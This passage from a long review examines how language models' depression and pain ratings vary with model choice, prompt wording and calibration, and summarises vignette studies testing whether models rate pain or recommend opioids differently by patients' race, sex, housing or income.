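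Some of these raters were poor, with AUCs as low as 0.34, which is worse than guessing. But 540 reached an AUC of at least 0.70, and two raters drawn at random from these still disagreed on 40% of participants on average. Among the 75 that also correctly classified at least 70% of the people above the threshold and at least 70% of those below it, disagreement fell to 12%. A clinic could not identify those 75 without questionnaire answers to check them against. Lin also selected 44 raters that a careful clinician might choose without seeing the results, and they disagreed on 31% of participants.

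No clinicians rated the same transcripts, so it is unknown whether two psychiatrists would have disagreed less often.

### Dividing up the variation

To find out which choices mattered most, Lin used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing. It treats each score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + \text{patient} + \text{model} + \text{wording} + \dots + \text{interactions}$$

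The patient term is how far a patient's average score across all raters is from the average for all patients. The model term is how far a model's average score is from the average for all models. An interaction is a difference that depends on two or more factors together. If one model scores every patient three points higher than another model does, that is a model effect, but if it scores only some patients higher, that is an interaction between patient and model. Because every rater scored every interview, researchers can estimate how much each term varies and express it as a share of the total variation in scores.

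This analysis covered the 330 raters that added up eight symptom scores and used weighted averages.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format together | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between patients | 10.5% |
| Patient and model together | 8.1% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Model and wording together | 4.2% |
| Everything else | 17.8% |

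The choice of model therefore accounted for almost three times as much variance as stable differences between patients. The published variances correspond to standard deviations of 2.6 PHQ-8 points between models and 1.6 between patients. Moon and colleagues report a much larger standard deviation, 5.9, for the participants' own totals. So differences between patients account for a small share of the variance partly because the raters' scores, taken together, understated those differences, as GPT-4's did with the pain narratives.

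Including every interaction that involves the patient raises the patient's share of the variation from 10.5% to 31%, so the lower figure does not capture the full influence of what the patient said. The result also depends on which models are analyzed. The smallest, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, typically overrated people by 7.3 points and flagged 99% of them. When Lin left out each developer's models in turn, the variation between models ranged from 1.9 to 6.3 times the variation between patients. The model mattered more than the patient in every version of the analysis, but the exact ratio is a poor guide to other sets of models.

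Generalizability theory also gives two summary coefficients. The first ignores constant differences between raters, like the consistency form of the ICC, while the second, called dependability, counts them as error, like the absolute-agreement form. For a single model, wording and format, the first coefficient was 0.37 and dependability was 0.11. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised the first to 0.85 but dependability only to 0.55. Averaging many raters therefore gives a fairly stable order of patients, but the level of the scores still depends heavily on which raters are included.

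Lin then ran the same analysis, with the code fixed in advance, on the 86 additional E-DAIC interviews. Differences between models accounted for 26.2% of the variation and stable differences between patients for 13.0%. Acceptable raters again disagreed on 40% of participants. Because these interviews came from the same laboratory and followed the same protocol, they test whether the first result was due to chance more than whether it holds in a new setting.

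### Two models with almost the same AUC

Comparing Qwen2.5 7B with Mistral 7B shows how ranking differs from calibration. For each model, the table below uses the set-up with the median AUC. The first three rows are the study's figures, scaled to 100 people of whom 30 scored 10 or more on the questionnaire. The other rows are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
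| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Missed, of the 30 who reached the threshold | 14 | 1 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 29 |
| Wrongly flagged, of the 70 who did not | 8 | 51 |

As with raters A and B earlier, the AUC does not reflect how high or low the scores are overall. A clinic using Qwen would miss almost half of the patients who need further assessment, and one using Mistral would refer most of its patients for it.

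The share of people a rater flags depends mainly on its offset. Lin fitted the curve

$$\text{share flagged} = \Phi\left(\frac{b - c}{s}\right)$$

where $b$ is the rater's offset, $c$ is the offset at which it flags half of the participants, $s$ sets how steep the curve is, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. This one number explained 91% of the variation in the share flagged. Near the middle of the curve, each extra point of offset flagged another 13 people in 100. Some of this fit is arithmetic, since higher scores are bound to cross a fixed line more often, as Lin acknowledges. But it does mean that a published AUC, without an offset, tells a clinic almost nothing about how many referrals to expect.

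Among pairs of models with similar AUCs, Lin chose the pair with the largest gap in the share of participants flagged, so this example is extreme. The Qwen set-up is also unusual for its own model. It flagged 24% of participants, while the median across all 80 Qwen2.5 7B set-ups was 67%. The typical gap is smaller but still large. Among pairs of acceptable raters whose AUCs differed by no more than 0.02, the median gap in the share flagged was 28 percentage points.

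If one rater flags 24 people in 100 and another flags 80, they must disagree about at least 56, even if they rank everyone identically. This forced disagreement accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement among acceptable raters. To remove it, Lin had each rater flag the same number of people, starting with those it scored highest. Raters then disagreed about 18% of participants, so about 30% of the people flagged by one rater were not flagged by the other. The remaining disagreement was mostly about people with totals of 5 or more, whereas almost half of the disagreement under the fixed threshold had been about participants with few or no symptoms.

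### Answering as the patient or as a psychiatrist

One of the five prompt wordings instructed the model to fill in the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf, using only the interview. Another instructed it to rate the participant as an experienced psychiatrist would, and a third to imagine being the participant and answer as that person would. The fourth instructed it to use indirect cues such as tone and avoidance. The last instructed it to count only symptoms the participant explicitly reported and to score anything not discussed as "not at all".

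Each figure in the next table is the median percentage of participants who got a different decision when Lin changed one choice and held the rest fixed. The other wordings are compared with the first, neutral one.

| Change | Threshold of 10 | Equal numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall total instead of eight symptom scores | 24% | 15% |
| Undiscussed symptoms count as absent | 21% | 14% |
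| Reversed answer letters | 20% | 21% |
| Whole conversation instead of the participant's speech | 11% | 17% |
| Answer as the participant | 8% | 11% |
| Use tone and other indirect cues | 8% | 11% |
| Rate as a psychiatrist | 7% | 8% |

Telling these models to answer as the patient or as a psychiatrist made little difference, and it changed far fewer decisions than switching models did. This matters because real patients and clinicians often disagree, and a developer might hope to get either point of view by asking for it.

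The study can't show whether either instruction brought the model's scores closer to those of the person it named. It included no psychiatrists' ratings, and both prompts asked for the same self-report questionnaire, so the model prompted as a psychiatrist estimated a patient's answers instead of using a clinician's scale. Combining the psychiatrist prompt with the Hamilton scale, which clinicians fill in, might change the scores more.

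Reversing the letters changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85, though it should have made no difference. In the normal version, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and the reversed version swapped the order. A model that tends to pick A regardless of the question would produce this pattern, because its scores would be too low in the normal version and too high in the reversed one. The raters also ranked people less accurately with letters. When they summed symptom scores, their median AUC was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters.

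The rule about undiscussed symptoms is a decision about how to assess someone, and it lowered the share flagged by a median of 27 percentage points. EVIDIAL found that these interviews seldom establish whether a particular symptom was present, so the rule applies to many of the scores. A clinic should know whether its software follows the rule.

Technical choices that a clinic might never hear about also changed the model's decisions. Running Qwen2.5 7B in compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of decisions. Replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones changed 5%.

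Bad raters are also hard to spot from their answers alone. Internal consistency, a common check, measures whether a rater's eight symptom scores tend to rise and fall together. It was high for most raters but had almost no relation to their AUC (a correlation of 0.02), since one mistaken impression can shift all eight scores together. Agreement between a rater's scores under different wordings was more strongly related to AUC (a correlation of 0.71). But choosing the set-up that agreed best across wordings did no better than using the neutral wording with digits.

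### Recalibrating with 40 participants

Because so much of the disagreement comes from offsets, a clinic could correct for them by collecting some questionnaires of its own. Lin tested this 200 times, each time drawing 40 participants at random, using their PHQ-8 totals to adjust each rater's scores, and checking the results on the remaining participants.

One method sets the rater's cut-off so that it flags the same share of people. If 12 of the 40 participants scored 10 or more, the clinic chooses a cut-off at which the rater also flags 12. A rater that scores everyone too high therefore gets a higher cut-off. Another method sets the cut-off low enough to catch at least 80% of the participants who scored 10 or more.

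| Method | Correct decisions | People above the threshold caught | Disagreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold of 10 | 61% | 83% | 40% |
| Subtract the average offset | 75% | 39% | 18% |
| Match the share flagged | 75% | 56% | 20% |
| Catch at least 80% of the 40's positives | 68% | 78% | 27% |

Matching the share of interviews flagged raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved disagreement. On the 86 new interviews, it raised accuracy from 59% to 75%.

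About 70% of the participants scored below 10, so a rater that flagged nobody would be right about 70% of the time. The uncorrected raters were less accurate than that, and the recalibrated ones were only five points more accurate. Recalibration also meant that the raters flagged fewer of the people who scored 10 or higher, 56% instead of 83%. The uncorrected raters had caught more of them largely because they flagged so many people overall.

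Raters still disagreed about one person in five after recalibration, because moving a cut-off doesn't change the order in which a rater places people. Using 80 participants instead of 40 did not change the rate of disagreement. Two clinics with well-calibrated models could refer the same number of patients and still refer different ones.

A correction may also fail in a new setting. When Lin took the offsets from the first set of interviews and subtracted them from scores on the 86 new ones, the median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, but 34% of those participants had reached the threshold. Cut-offs that matched the share flagged worked better, flagging 37%. A clinic that only wants to know how many of its patients are depressed may not need the model, because the 40 questionnaires alone gave nearly as precise an estimate as the questionnaires and the model together.

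### What may differ in larger models

The licence for the interviews required Lin to run everything on a local computer, which ruled out the large commercial models. The 11 models tested are small and mostly date from 2024. They also had to answer immediately, whereas newer models usually reason first. The effect of reversing the letters is among the results least likely to hold for stronger models, because a model that can work out what the letters mean may not be affected by their order.

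The offsets might also shrink with larger models. Among the 11 models, the larger ones ranked people better but were not better calibrated. But *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* tested a wider range of sizes, comparing the models' severity scores with researchers' ratings. For the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.51 and the ICC only 0.18. They were 0.80 and 0.74 for a model with 70 billion parameters, and 0.78 and 0.77 for one with 80 billion. The gap between correlation and ICC, which reflects errors in the level and spread of the scores, was almost gone in these two larger models.

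*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models against self-reports of post-traumatic stress from 1,437 people who had responded to the attack on the World Trade Center. Two Llama models both had a correlation of 0.43 with the self-reports, but the average error was 11.0 points for the model with 70 billion parameters and 13.8 points for the one with 405 billion. Changing the prompt for the smaller model also affected its average error more than its correlation. When the researchers asked it directly for a total score and told it how scores were distributed in this group, its average error fell from 11.0 to 7.8 points, while its correlation rose only from 0.44 to 0.45.

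Rescaling a model's scores to match the distribution of the self-reports also reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's error, from 11.0 to 8.3. It did not help OpenAI's GPT-5, whose error rose from 7.9 to 8.5, presumably because its scores had little offset to correct. This is some evidence that stronger models are better calibrated from the start. But Kaliosis and colleagues tested a wide range of prompts only on Llama, so they don't show how much GPT-5's scores depend on the wording.

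Their study also had two experts read and rate 187 of the transcripts. The experts' ratings correlated with the self-reports at 0.44, compared with 0.53 for Llama and 0.59 for GPT-5. The experts agreed almost perfectly with each other (ICC = 0.96), so random error in their ratings explains little of the difference. They seem to have shared a view of these patients that differed from the patients' own. The researchers had picked the best-performing models for this comparison, which may somewhat exaggerate the models' lead.

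A prompt can still strongly affect larger models. Lenz and colleagues tested ten models on the simulated psychiatric interviews, with and without official definitions of the symptoms. The definitions raised the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro from 70% to 72%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 67% to 62%. On the depression interview alone, Claude's accuracy fell from 84% to 68%. The two most accurate models also changed the least, which is consistent with sensitivity to prompts declining as models improve, though three interviews are a small sample.

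In *Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews* (2025), the prompt mattered most for people who had many symptoms but did not have PTSD. Llama correctly judged that 66% of them did not have PTSD when told to reason step by step, compared with 56% with a plain prompt and 22% when the prompt included worked examples. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which scored depression in online posts, the model found 60% more symptoms when the prompt set a lower threshold for counting a symptom as present. Agreement with the criterion hardly changed (a weighted kappa of 0.51 instead of 0.53) because the researchers had refitted the cut-offs.

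Chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, which adds another source of variation that Lin's method excluded. *Feasibility study on a noninvasive assessment of ALS patient emotional state* describes running the same interview transcripts twice through each of three chatbots. The two scores differed by more than two points (the largest possible difference was four) on at least one of four questions in 20% of cases for Claude, 40% for ChatGPT and 80% for Gemini.

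### Whether stated confidence predicts error

Variation between raters would do less harm if we could tell which of a model's scores to distrust. The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Moon and colleagues did this with the Korean recordings of happy and painful memories, and the model did worse on the predictions it was more confident about.

The probabilities inside the same model worked much better. The model correctly predicted whether someone would score 5 or more on the PHQ-9 for 72.8% of the 740 people in the test set. Accuracy was 80.0% among the roughly two thirds of people for whom the confidence calculated from those probabilities was at least 0.5, and 92.9% among the 11.5% for whom it was at least 0.95. This measure concerns only whether someone scores 5 or more, so it could be high even when the model is poor at distinguishing a total of 8 from one of 20.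 Many commercial chatbots also don't give users access to these probabilities.

The models' stated confidence was somewhat informative in the study of students' life-history interviews. Li and colleagues asked the models to rate how strongly the transcript supported each symptom the models reported. Changing every weakly supported "yes" to "no" raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the structured interview's score from 0.57 to 0.64, and GPT-4o's from 0.56 to 0.62. The same change made almost no difference when the models read the structured interview, where the students had already answered yes or no. The researchers describe these ratings as a measure of evidence, separate from the model's own uncertainty. That may be why the ratings helped, since a model can judge from the text how much a student said about a symptom.

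Studies in other fields mostly suggest that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is reliable. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared models from seven companies on measures such as political and climate risk. About 30% of scores came with a stated confidence of exactly 0.80, and confidence had almost no relation to how far a model's score was from the seven models' consensus (correlation −0.08). In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a model predicted which patients would develop a complication after bleeding in the brain. Its average confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong.

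None of these studies measured whether a model's stated confidence in a depression or pain score predicts how far off the score is. Until someone does, stated confidence is a weak basis for deciding which patients a clinician should check.

Alternatively, several raters can be compared. Lin tried keeping only the decisions on which at least 80% of the recalibrated raters agreed and leaving the rest for human review. The majority verdict was right for 86% of the people who remained, compared with 78% of everyone. But most of the gain came from setting aside hard cases, which included 21 of the 45 people above the threshold and 22 of the 104 below it. Among the people above the threshold on whom the raters agreed, the majority still missed 44%.

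## Experiments that change the patient's race, sex or social position

A patient's score might change with details unrelated to their symptoms, just as it can change with the model or the prompt. Researchers test this with vignettes, short written cases in which they change one detail, such as the patient's race, and hold the rest fixed. Any consistent difference in scores between the versions must then come from that detail. Psychologists used the method on doctors and nurses long before anyone tried it on models.

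### Medical trainees and false beliefs about biology

In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) ran the human experiment that studies of language models copy most directly. They gave 222 White American medical students and residents two cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other White, as shown by name and stated race, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a painkiller. They then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of them false, such as that Black people have thicker skin.

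Half of the trainees marked at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. The trainees as a group did not rate the Black patient's pain lower than the White patient's, but the effect of the patient's race depended on their false beliefs. Trainees one standard deviation above the average in false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain 0.45 points lower than the White patient's, and those one standard deviation below rated it 0.48 points higher. Even the trainees one standard deviation above the average gave the false statements an average rating of about 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, between "probably untrue" and "possibly untrue".

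The difference between the two patients' pain ratings arose because trainees with more false beliefs rated the White patient's pain higher, while ratings of the Black patient's pain hardly changed with belief. The experiment is often remembered as showing that false beliefs make trainees underrate Black patients' pain. Because the patients were invented, nobody can say which ratings were too high or too low.

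The researchers counted prescribing an opioid or similar drug as correct in both cases because most of the ten experienced physicians they consulted would have done so. Trainees with more false beliefs were 15 percentage points less likely to choose correctly for the Black patient than for the White one, while those with fewer showed no significant difference. Across all trainees, the racial gap in pain ratings correlated at 0.46 with the gap in correct treatment.

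*Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that Black and White Americans, including nurses, assume that Black people feel less pain, and traced this assumption to beliefs about status and hardship. Race may therefore be partly a proxy for status and hardship, which is a reason to test labels such as "low-income" as well as race.

### GPT-4, Gemini and three Chinese models

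Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated Hoffman and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. They created a "twin" of each trainee by giving the model that person's age, sex and year of training. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by the patient's race. The median rating was 6 for Gemini, 7 for GPT-4 and 8 for the trainees. Gemini accepted 24% of the false statements about race, compared with 9% for GPT-4 and 12% for the trainees.

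Deb and Rodman also report an interaction between race and false beliefs, with an odds ratio of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64). A ratio of 1 would mean that false beliefs had the same relation to ratings of both patients. A ratio below 1 means that as false beliefs increased, the Black patient became less likely than the White patient to get a rating above 7. The confidence interval is wide, so the effect could be very large or fairly modest.

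The estimate also pools the two models with the 222 trainees, whose answers had already shown this interaction in 2016. Deb and Rodman's published results don't establish their conclusion that the interaction does not depend on whether the rater is a human or a model. The terms they report compare models and trainees on how false beliefs relate to pain ratings, regardless of the patient's race. Showing that the models share the racial pattern would require a term that combines rater, race and beliefs. Even the simpler term is almost uninformative for GPT-4, with an interval from 0.00 to about 1,313.

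Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024), in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, took 40 real hospital cases of abdominal, back, head or muscle and joint pain and removed the patient's race and sex. They then added every combination of six racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, which made 480 versions. GPT-4 and Gemini rated the pain and recommended treatment for each version. Neither race nor sex affected the ratings or recommendations.

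The two models did differ. According to the hospital group Mass General Brigham's own account, *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, GPT-4 most often rated the pain as severe and Gemini as moderate. (The paper's abstract describes Gemini as more likely to choose "severe", but its odds ratio of 0.57 fits the hospital group's account.) Yet Gemini had about twice the odds of recommending a strong opioid.

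A third study from 2024, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues), used eight vignettes written to test nurses for bias and changed only the patient's race and gender. GPT-4 rated its agreement with statements about each patient from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), 25 times per version. In one vignette, the statement was that the patient was exaggerating their pain.

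| Patient | Mean agreement that the patient is exaggerating |
|---|---|
| White man | 3.84 |
| Asian man | 3.44 |
| Asian woman | 3.12 |
| Hispanic man | 3.12 |
| Black man | 2.76 |
| Hispanic woman | 2.72 |
| Black woman | 2.24 |

GPT-4's ratings therefore showed the most suspicion of the White man and the least of the Black woman, the reverse of what research on human bias would predict. But its ratings did not favor Black men on every statement. On whether the patient was abusing Percocet, an opioid painkiller, Black men scored 2.80 and women of the four groups scored 2.20 to 2.36, though all of these scores indicate disagreement. Ratings differed significantly by race or gender on five of the 22 statements rated this way, and one vignette is too little evidence that GPT-4 generally rates White men's pain as less believable.

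Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave the same eight vignettes to three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance, producing 32 versions of each vignette. The models agreed slightly more with statements about treating pain when the patient was a man (4.25 versus 4.12 in one case and 3.24 versus 3.07 in another). Liu and colleagues attribute the lower estimate of women's need for pain medication to Qwen in particular.

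These gaps are about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. They are statistically significant partly because the models gave about 1,200 answers per statement for each sex. The models judged whether to treat the pain but never rated how severe it was, so a model could agree less with giving a woman medication while judging her pain to be just as bad.

### Ten models and 34 versions of each patient

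*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in people with cancer, and two physicians checked the cases. Each case had 34 versions. One called the person only "patient", and the others added labels for race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income, employment or housing, alone or in combination. Ten models each answered ten questions about every version, giving 3.4 million answers.

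Average pain scores were almost identical for all groups, but other answers differed. The table covers patients without cancer and compares each group with the unlabelled version. The risk score averages the model's ratings of addiction risk, drug-seeking and likely failure to follow treatment.

| Label | Odds of an opioid recommendation | Change in risk score | Odds of attributing an effect on pain to psychological stress |
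|---|---|---|---|
| Black and unhoused | 1.73 times | +1.19 | 8.35 times |
| Unhoused, race not stated | 1.64 times | +1.45 | 7.45 times |
| White and unhoused | 1.61 times | +1.40 | 5.51 times |
| Low-income | 0.78 times | +0.51 | 2.51 times |

The odds ratios for opioids make the differences look larger than they were. Among patients without cancer, models recommended opioids in about 36% to 41% of cases across the groups, compared with 38% for the unlabelled patient. These percentages give an odds ratio of only about 1.15 for Black unhoused patients. The published figure is probably higher because it compares versions of the same case, and many cases would get the same recommendation whatever the label, so the label can matter a lot in borderline cases without changing the overall percentage much. Among patients with cancer, the rate was 80% for the unlabelled patient and 85% for Black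 unhoused patients.

Gay and lesbian patients also had higher odds of an opioid recommendation, with odds ratios of 1.31 for those labelled Black and 1.21 for those labelled White. Some other differences were trivial. For example, the risk score for Black gay or lesbian patients was only 0.04 points higher, which was statistically significant because the study was so large.

Models recommended more opioids for unhoused patients while rating them as higher risk, which Omar and colleagues find hard to reconcile. The two results are less contradictory given that most of the increase in the risk score reflects doubt that the patient would follow the treatment plan. In cases without cancer, expected compliance fell from 7.39 to 4.66 out of 10 when the patient was unhoused, which accounts for about two thirds of the increase. The rest reflects greater concern about addiction and drug-seeking, which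 would be a reason for caution with opioids.

The models gave low-income and unemployed patients higher risk scores and, according to the researchers, recommended opioids for them less often. The researchers suggest that models associate low income with drug misuse and so withhold opioids. But middle-income patients had even lower odds of an opioid recommendation, at 0.72, and the paper doesn't report a higher risk score for them. So for at least one of these groups, something other than an association between low income and drug misuse must be affecting the recommendations.

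The largest differences were in how often models described psychological stress as affecting a patient's pain. They did so for 49% of unlabelled patients without cancer, 84% of Black unhoused patients and 39% of White patients. Unhoused people may well be under more stress, but a doctor who reads that stress is affecting someone's pain could take the physical cause less seriously, even if the pain score is the same.

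Later models have not clearly improved on this. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 labels and an unlabelled version, and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o recommended it for 41% to 73% of patients in comparable groups. GPT-5 also assigned several marginalized groups higher urgency but less advanced testing. The four questions covered urgency, testing, level of treatment and mental health, so the results do not show whether GPT-5 rates pain equally across groups.

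*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that draws on medical literature. The system was consistent across patient groups on urgency, tests and treatment, but it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about unhoused patients, compared with 9% of responses about patients with no sociodemographic label.

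### Taking the patient's own rating out of the case

Each of Omar and colleagues' vignettes included the patient's own pain rating from 0 to 10, which weakens their finding that models score pain equally across groups. A model that copies the rating will give every group the same score, even if its own judgment is biased. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested four models on cases that included a rating. Two models returned exactly that number every time, and the others did so in 83% and 61% of responses.

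Young and Matthews therefore replaced the rating in their six cases with a description of behaviour, such as pacing or guarding an injured leg. They varied the patient across four races and two sexes, sometimes stating these and sometimes implying them only through a name. They then extended the test to 17 models in 24 set-ups and added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a collection of pain cases designed by a clinician. Together, the two sets of cases produced 58,080 responses in this larger test.

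None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests in the whole study. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in average pain ratings was 0.17 points out of 10. For 237 of 238 comparisons, the data also ruled out a gap of more than a quarter of a point, far below the change of about two points that Young and Matthews treat as clinically important. Ratings for women and men did not differ in a consistent direction.

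They also measured how often a model changed its answer when they asked the same question again. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the question did. Young and colleagues' earlier study had no such baseline, so it is unclear how small a difference the study could have detected.

When Young and Matthews corrected only for the seven comparisons within each test, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's. With step-by-step reasoning on, it also offered Black men and women opioids about 10 percentage points more often. All six differences appeared when the case stated the patient's race. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to respond carefully to explicit mentions of race, but did not test this.

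Results can also depend on which names represent each group. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but almost all of the gap came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. Ratings for the other, Todd Walsh, were similar to everyone else's. If the study had used only Greg Baker to represent White men, it could have reported a reaction to one name as a racial difference.

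The results for opioids are less certain. The first experiment used six cases, too few to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, the researchers could rule out differences of more than 10 points in 229 of 238 comparisons of whether the model offered an opioid.

Equal scores can also come from a model whose ratings hardly change with the input. For each of the six cases, one small Llama model gave the same pain rating every time, whoever the patient was. In the first experiment, all four models used only two to four different numbers, so a slight bias might not have moved a score from 7 to 8.

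Still, this is the best evidence so far that models rate pain equally when given identical cases. Researchers who earlier gave Q-Pain to GPT-2 and GPT-3 found significant differences in treatment by race and gender, so newer models may lack a bias that older ones had. The choice of model now seems to matter much more than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. None of these studies varied the patient's age, so they don't show whether models underrate the pain of older people or children.

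### Equal scores and equal accuracy

Vignettes can show that a model treats otherwise identical cases differently, but not that it underestimates anyone's pain, because an invented patient has no self-report and the researcher chooses any pain score written into the case. Omar and colleagues present the comparison with an unlabelled patient as a way to avoid needing a correct answer. This comparison can detect unequal treatment, but it does not establish which group, if any, gets an accurate score.

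Suppose that $m_B$ and $m_W$ are a model's average pain scores for Black and White patients with the same written description, and $s_B$ and $s_W$ are the averages that such patients would report themselves. The model's offset is $m_B - s_B$ for one group and $m_W - s_W$ for the other. The difference between the offsets is

$$(m_B - s_B) - (m_W - s_W) = (m_B - m_W) - (s_B - s_W)$$

A vignette experiment measures only $m_B - m_W$, the difference between the model's ratings for Black and White patients. If the model rates both groups 6, the experiment finds no bias. But if the Black patients would report 8 and the White patients 7, the model underestimates Black patients' pain by two points and White patients' by one. This is plausible, because Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which Black patients tended to report more pain than White patients. A model could also give the two groups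 different scores and be equally accurate for both.

Measuring this requires real patients who rate their own pain. Hoffman and colleagues describe a study that used such ratings and found that physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. No study in this section made the same comparison with a language model. Young and colleagues came closest because they used real cases, but after they changed a patient's race or sex, the case no longer described a real person who could have rated their pain. The planned study of veterans' records could help, since it will compare a model's output with self-reports and check for differences by age and sex. Researchers have already tested software for knee X-rays against patients' own pain reports.

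Drug recommendations are a poor measure of how much pain a model thinks a patient has, because they also depend on factors such as the diagnosis, the risk of addiction and side effects, and how cautious the prescriber is. Gemini rated pain lower than GPT-4 did but recommended strong opioids more often. In Young and Matthews' study, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek's pain ratings by almost 0.4 points but cut its opioid offers by 9 to 13 percentage points. Running Gemma 3 on a different service left its pain ratings nearly unchanged but raised its high-dose recommendations by about 25 percentage points.

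Human clinicians, too, can treat patients differently after recognising their pain. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of patients with broken limbs in which 57% of Black patients and 74% of White patients received painkillers, although the two groups reported similar pain. Young and Matthews cite another in which 45% of women and 56% of men in an emergency department received opioids, again with similar pain scores.

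It is also unclear whether more opioids mean better care. Hoffman and colleagues counted an opioid as the correct treatment and failing to recommend one as undertreatment. Omar and colleagues worry that models gave marginalized patients too many opioids. Without an independent judgment of what each patient needed, a gap in prescribing could mean that one group was undertreated or that the other was overtreated.

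Keeping the text identical also removes one way bias could reach a model. In a real hospital, a clinician who doubts a patient may record fewer symptoms or describe them less sympathetically. A model that ignores race and sex could then still give that patient a lower score because of how the note was written.

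## Experiments that change how the clinical note describes the patient

When a language model is given only a clinician's note, its input includes any doubt the clinician expressed as well as the symptoms. Suppose a man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, says his pain is 10 out of 10. One clinician might write that he "still has 10/10 pain", and another that he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" Both notes record the same self-report, but someone who reads the second is more likely to discount it.

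Stigmatizing language is wording in a note that doubts, blames or demeans the patient. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that clinicians can copy such wording from one note to the next, so it may reach many later readers. Mary Catherine Beach, a physician who helped run several of the studies below, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) that the record may be a new clinician's only source of information about some patients.

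### Trainees who read one of two notes

In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) randomly gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about a fictional 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease. One note was neutral and the other used stigmatizing language. According to *Beyond Words*, the stigmatizing language reflected trends the researchers had seen in charts at their institution.

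Trainees' attitudes toward the patient, scored from 7 to 35, averaged 25.6 after the neutral note and 20.6 after the stigmatizing one. The residents also chose how intensively to treat his pain, scored from 2 to 7, and averaged 6.22 after the neutral note and 5.56 after the stigmatizing one. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, the language influenced trainees even when they recognised it as stigmatizing.

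### How often clinicians write this way

In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (2025), Beach, Harrigian and colleagues searched 13 million notes from one American health system for words that undermine a patient's credibility. Words such as "claims", "insists" and "adamant" suggest that the patient is insincere, and phrases such as "poor historian" suggest that they cannot describe their own illness reliably.

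After adjustment for factors such as age, insurance, addiction, severe mental illness and hospital department, notes about Black patients had 1.29 times the odds of containing undermining words as notes about White patients, and 0.82 times the odds of containing praise such as "good historian". The odds of undermining words were about the same for Hispanic patients as for White patients, and lower for Asian patients.

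These words could lead even a model that ignores race to rate Black patients' pain lower, but they are too rare to change group averages much. They appeared in about 1.1% of notes about Black patients and 0.7% of notes about White patients. Even if they lowered a model's pain score by two points out of ten in each of these notes, the average gap between the groups would be less than 0.01 points. Nearly all of the harm would fall on the patients whose notes contain the words.

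Subtler expressions of doubt are much more common. Beach and colleagues did not count quotation marks around patients' words, or phrases such as "she says she has a headache", because clinicians often use these without meaning to express doubt. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* used a broader definition and found doubting language in most of 54,936 hospital admission notes, again more often for Black patients than for White patients. If such routine phrases also influence models, the effect on group averages could be larger.

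### Nine models and four patients

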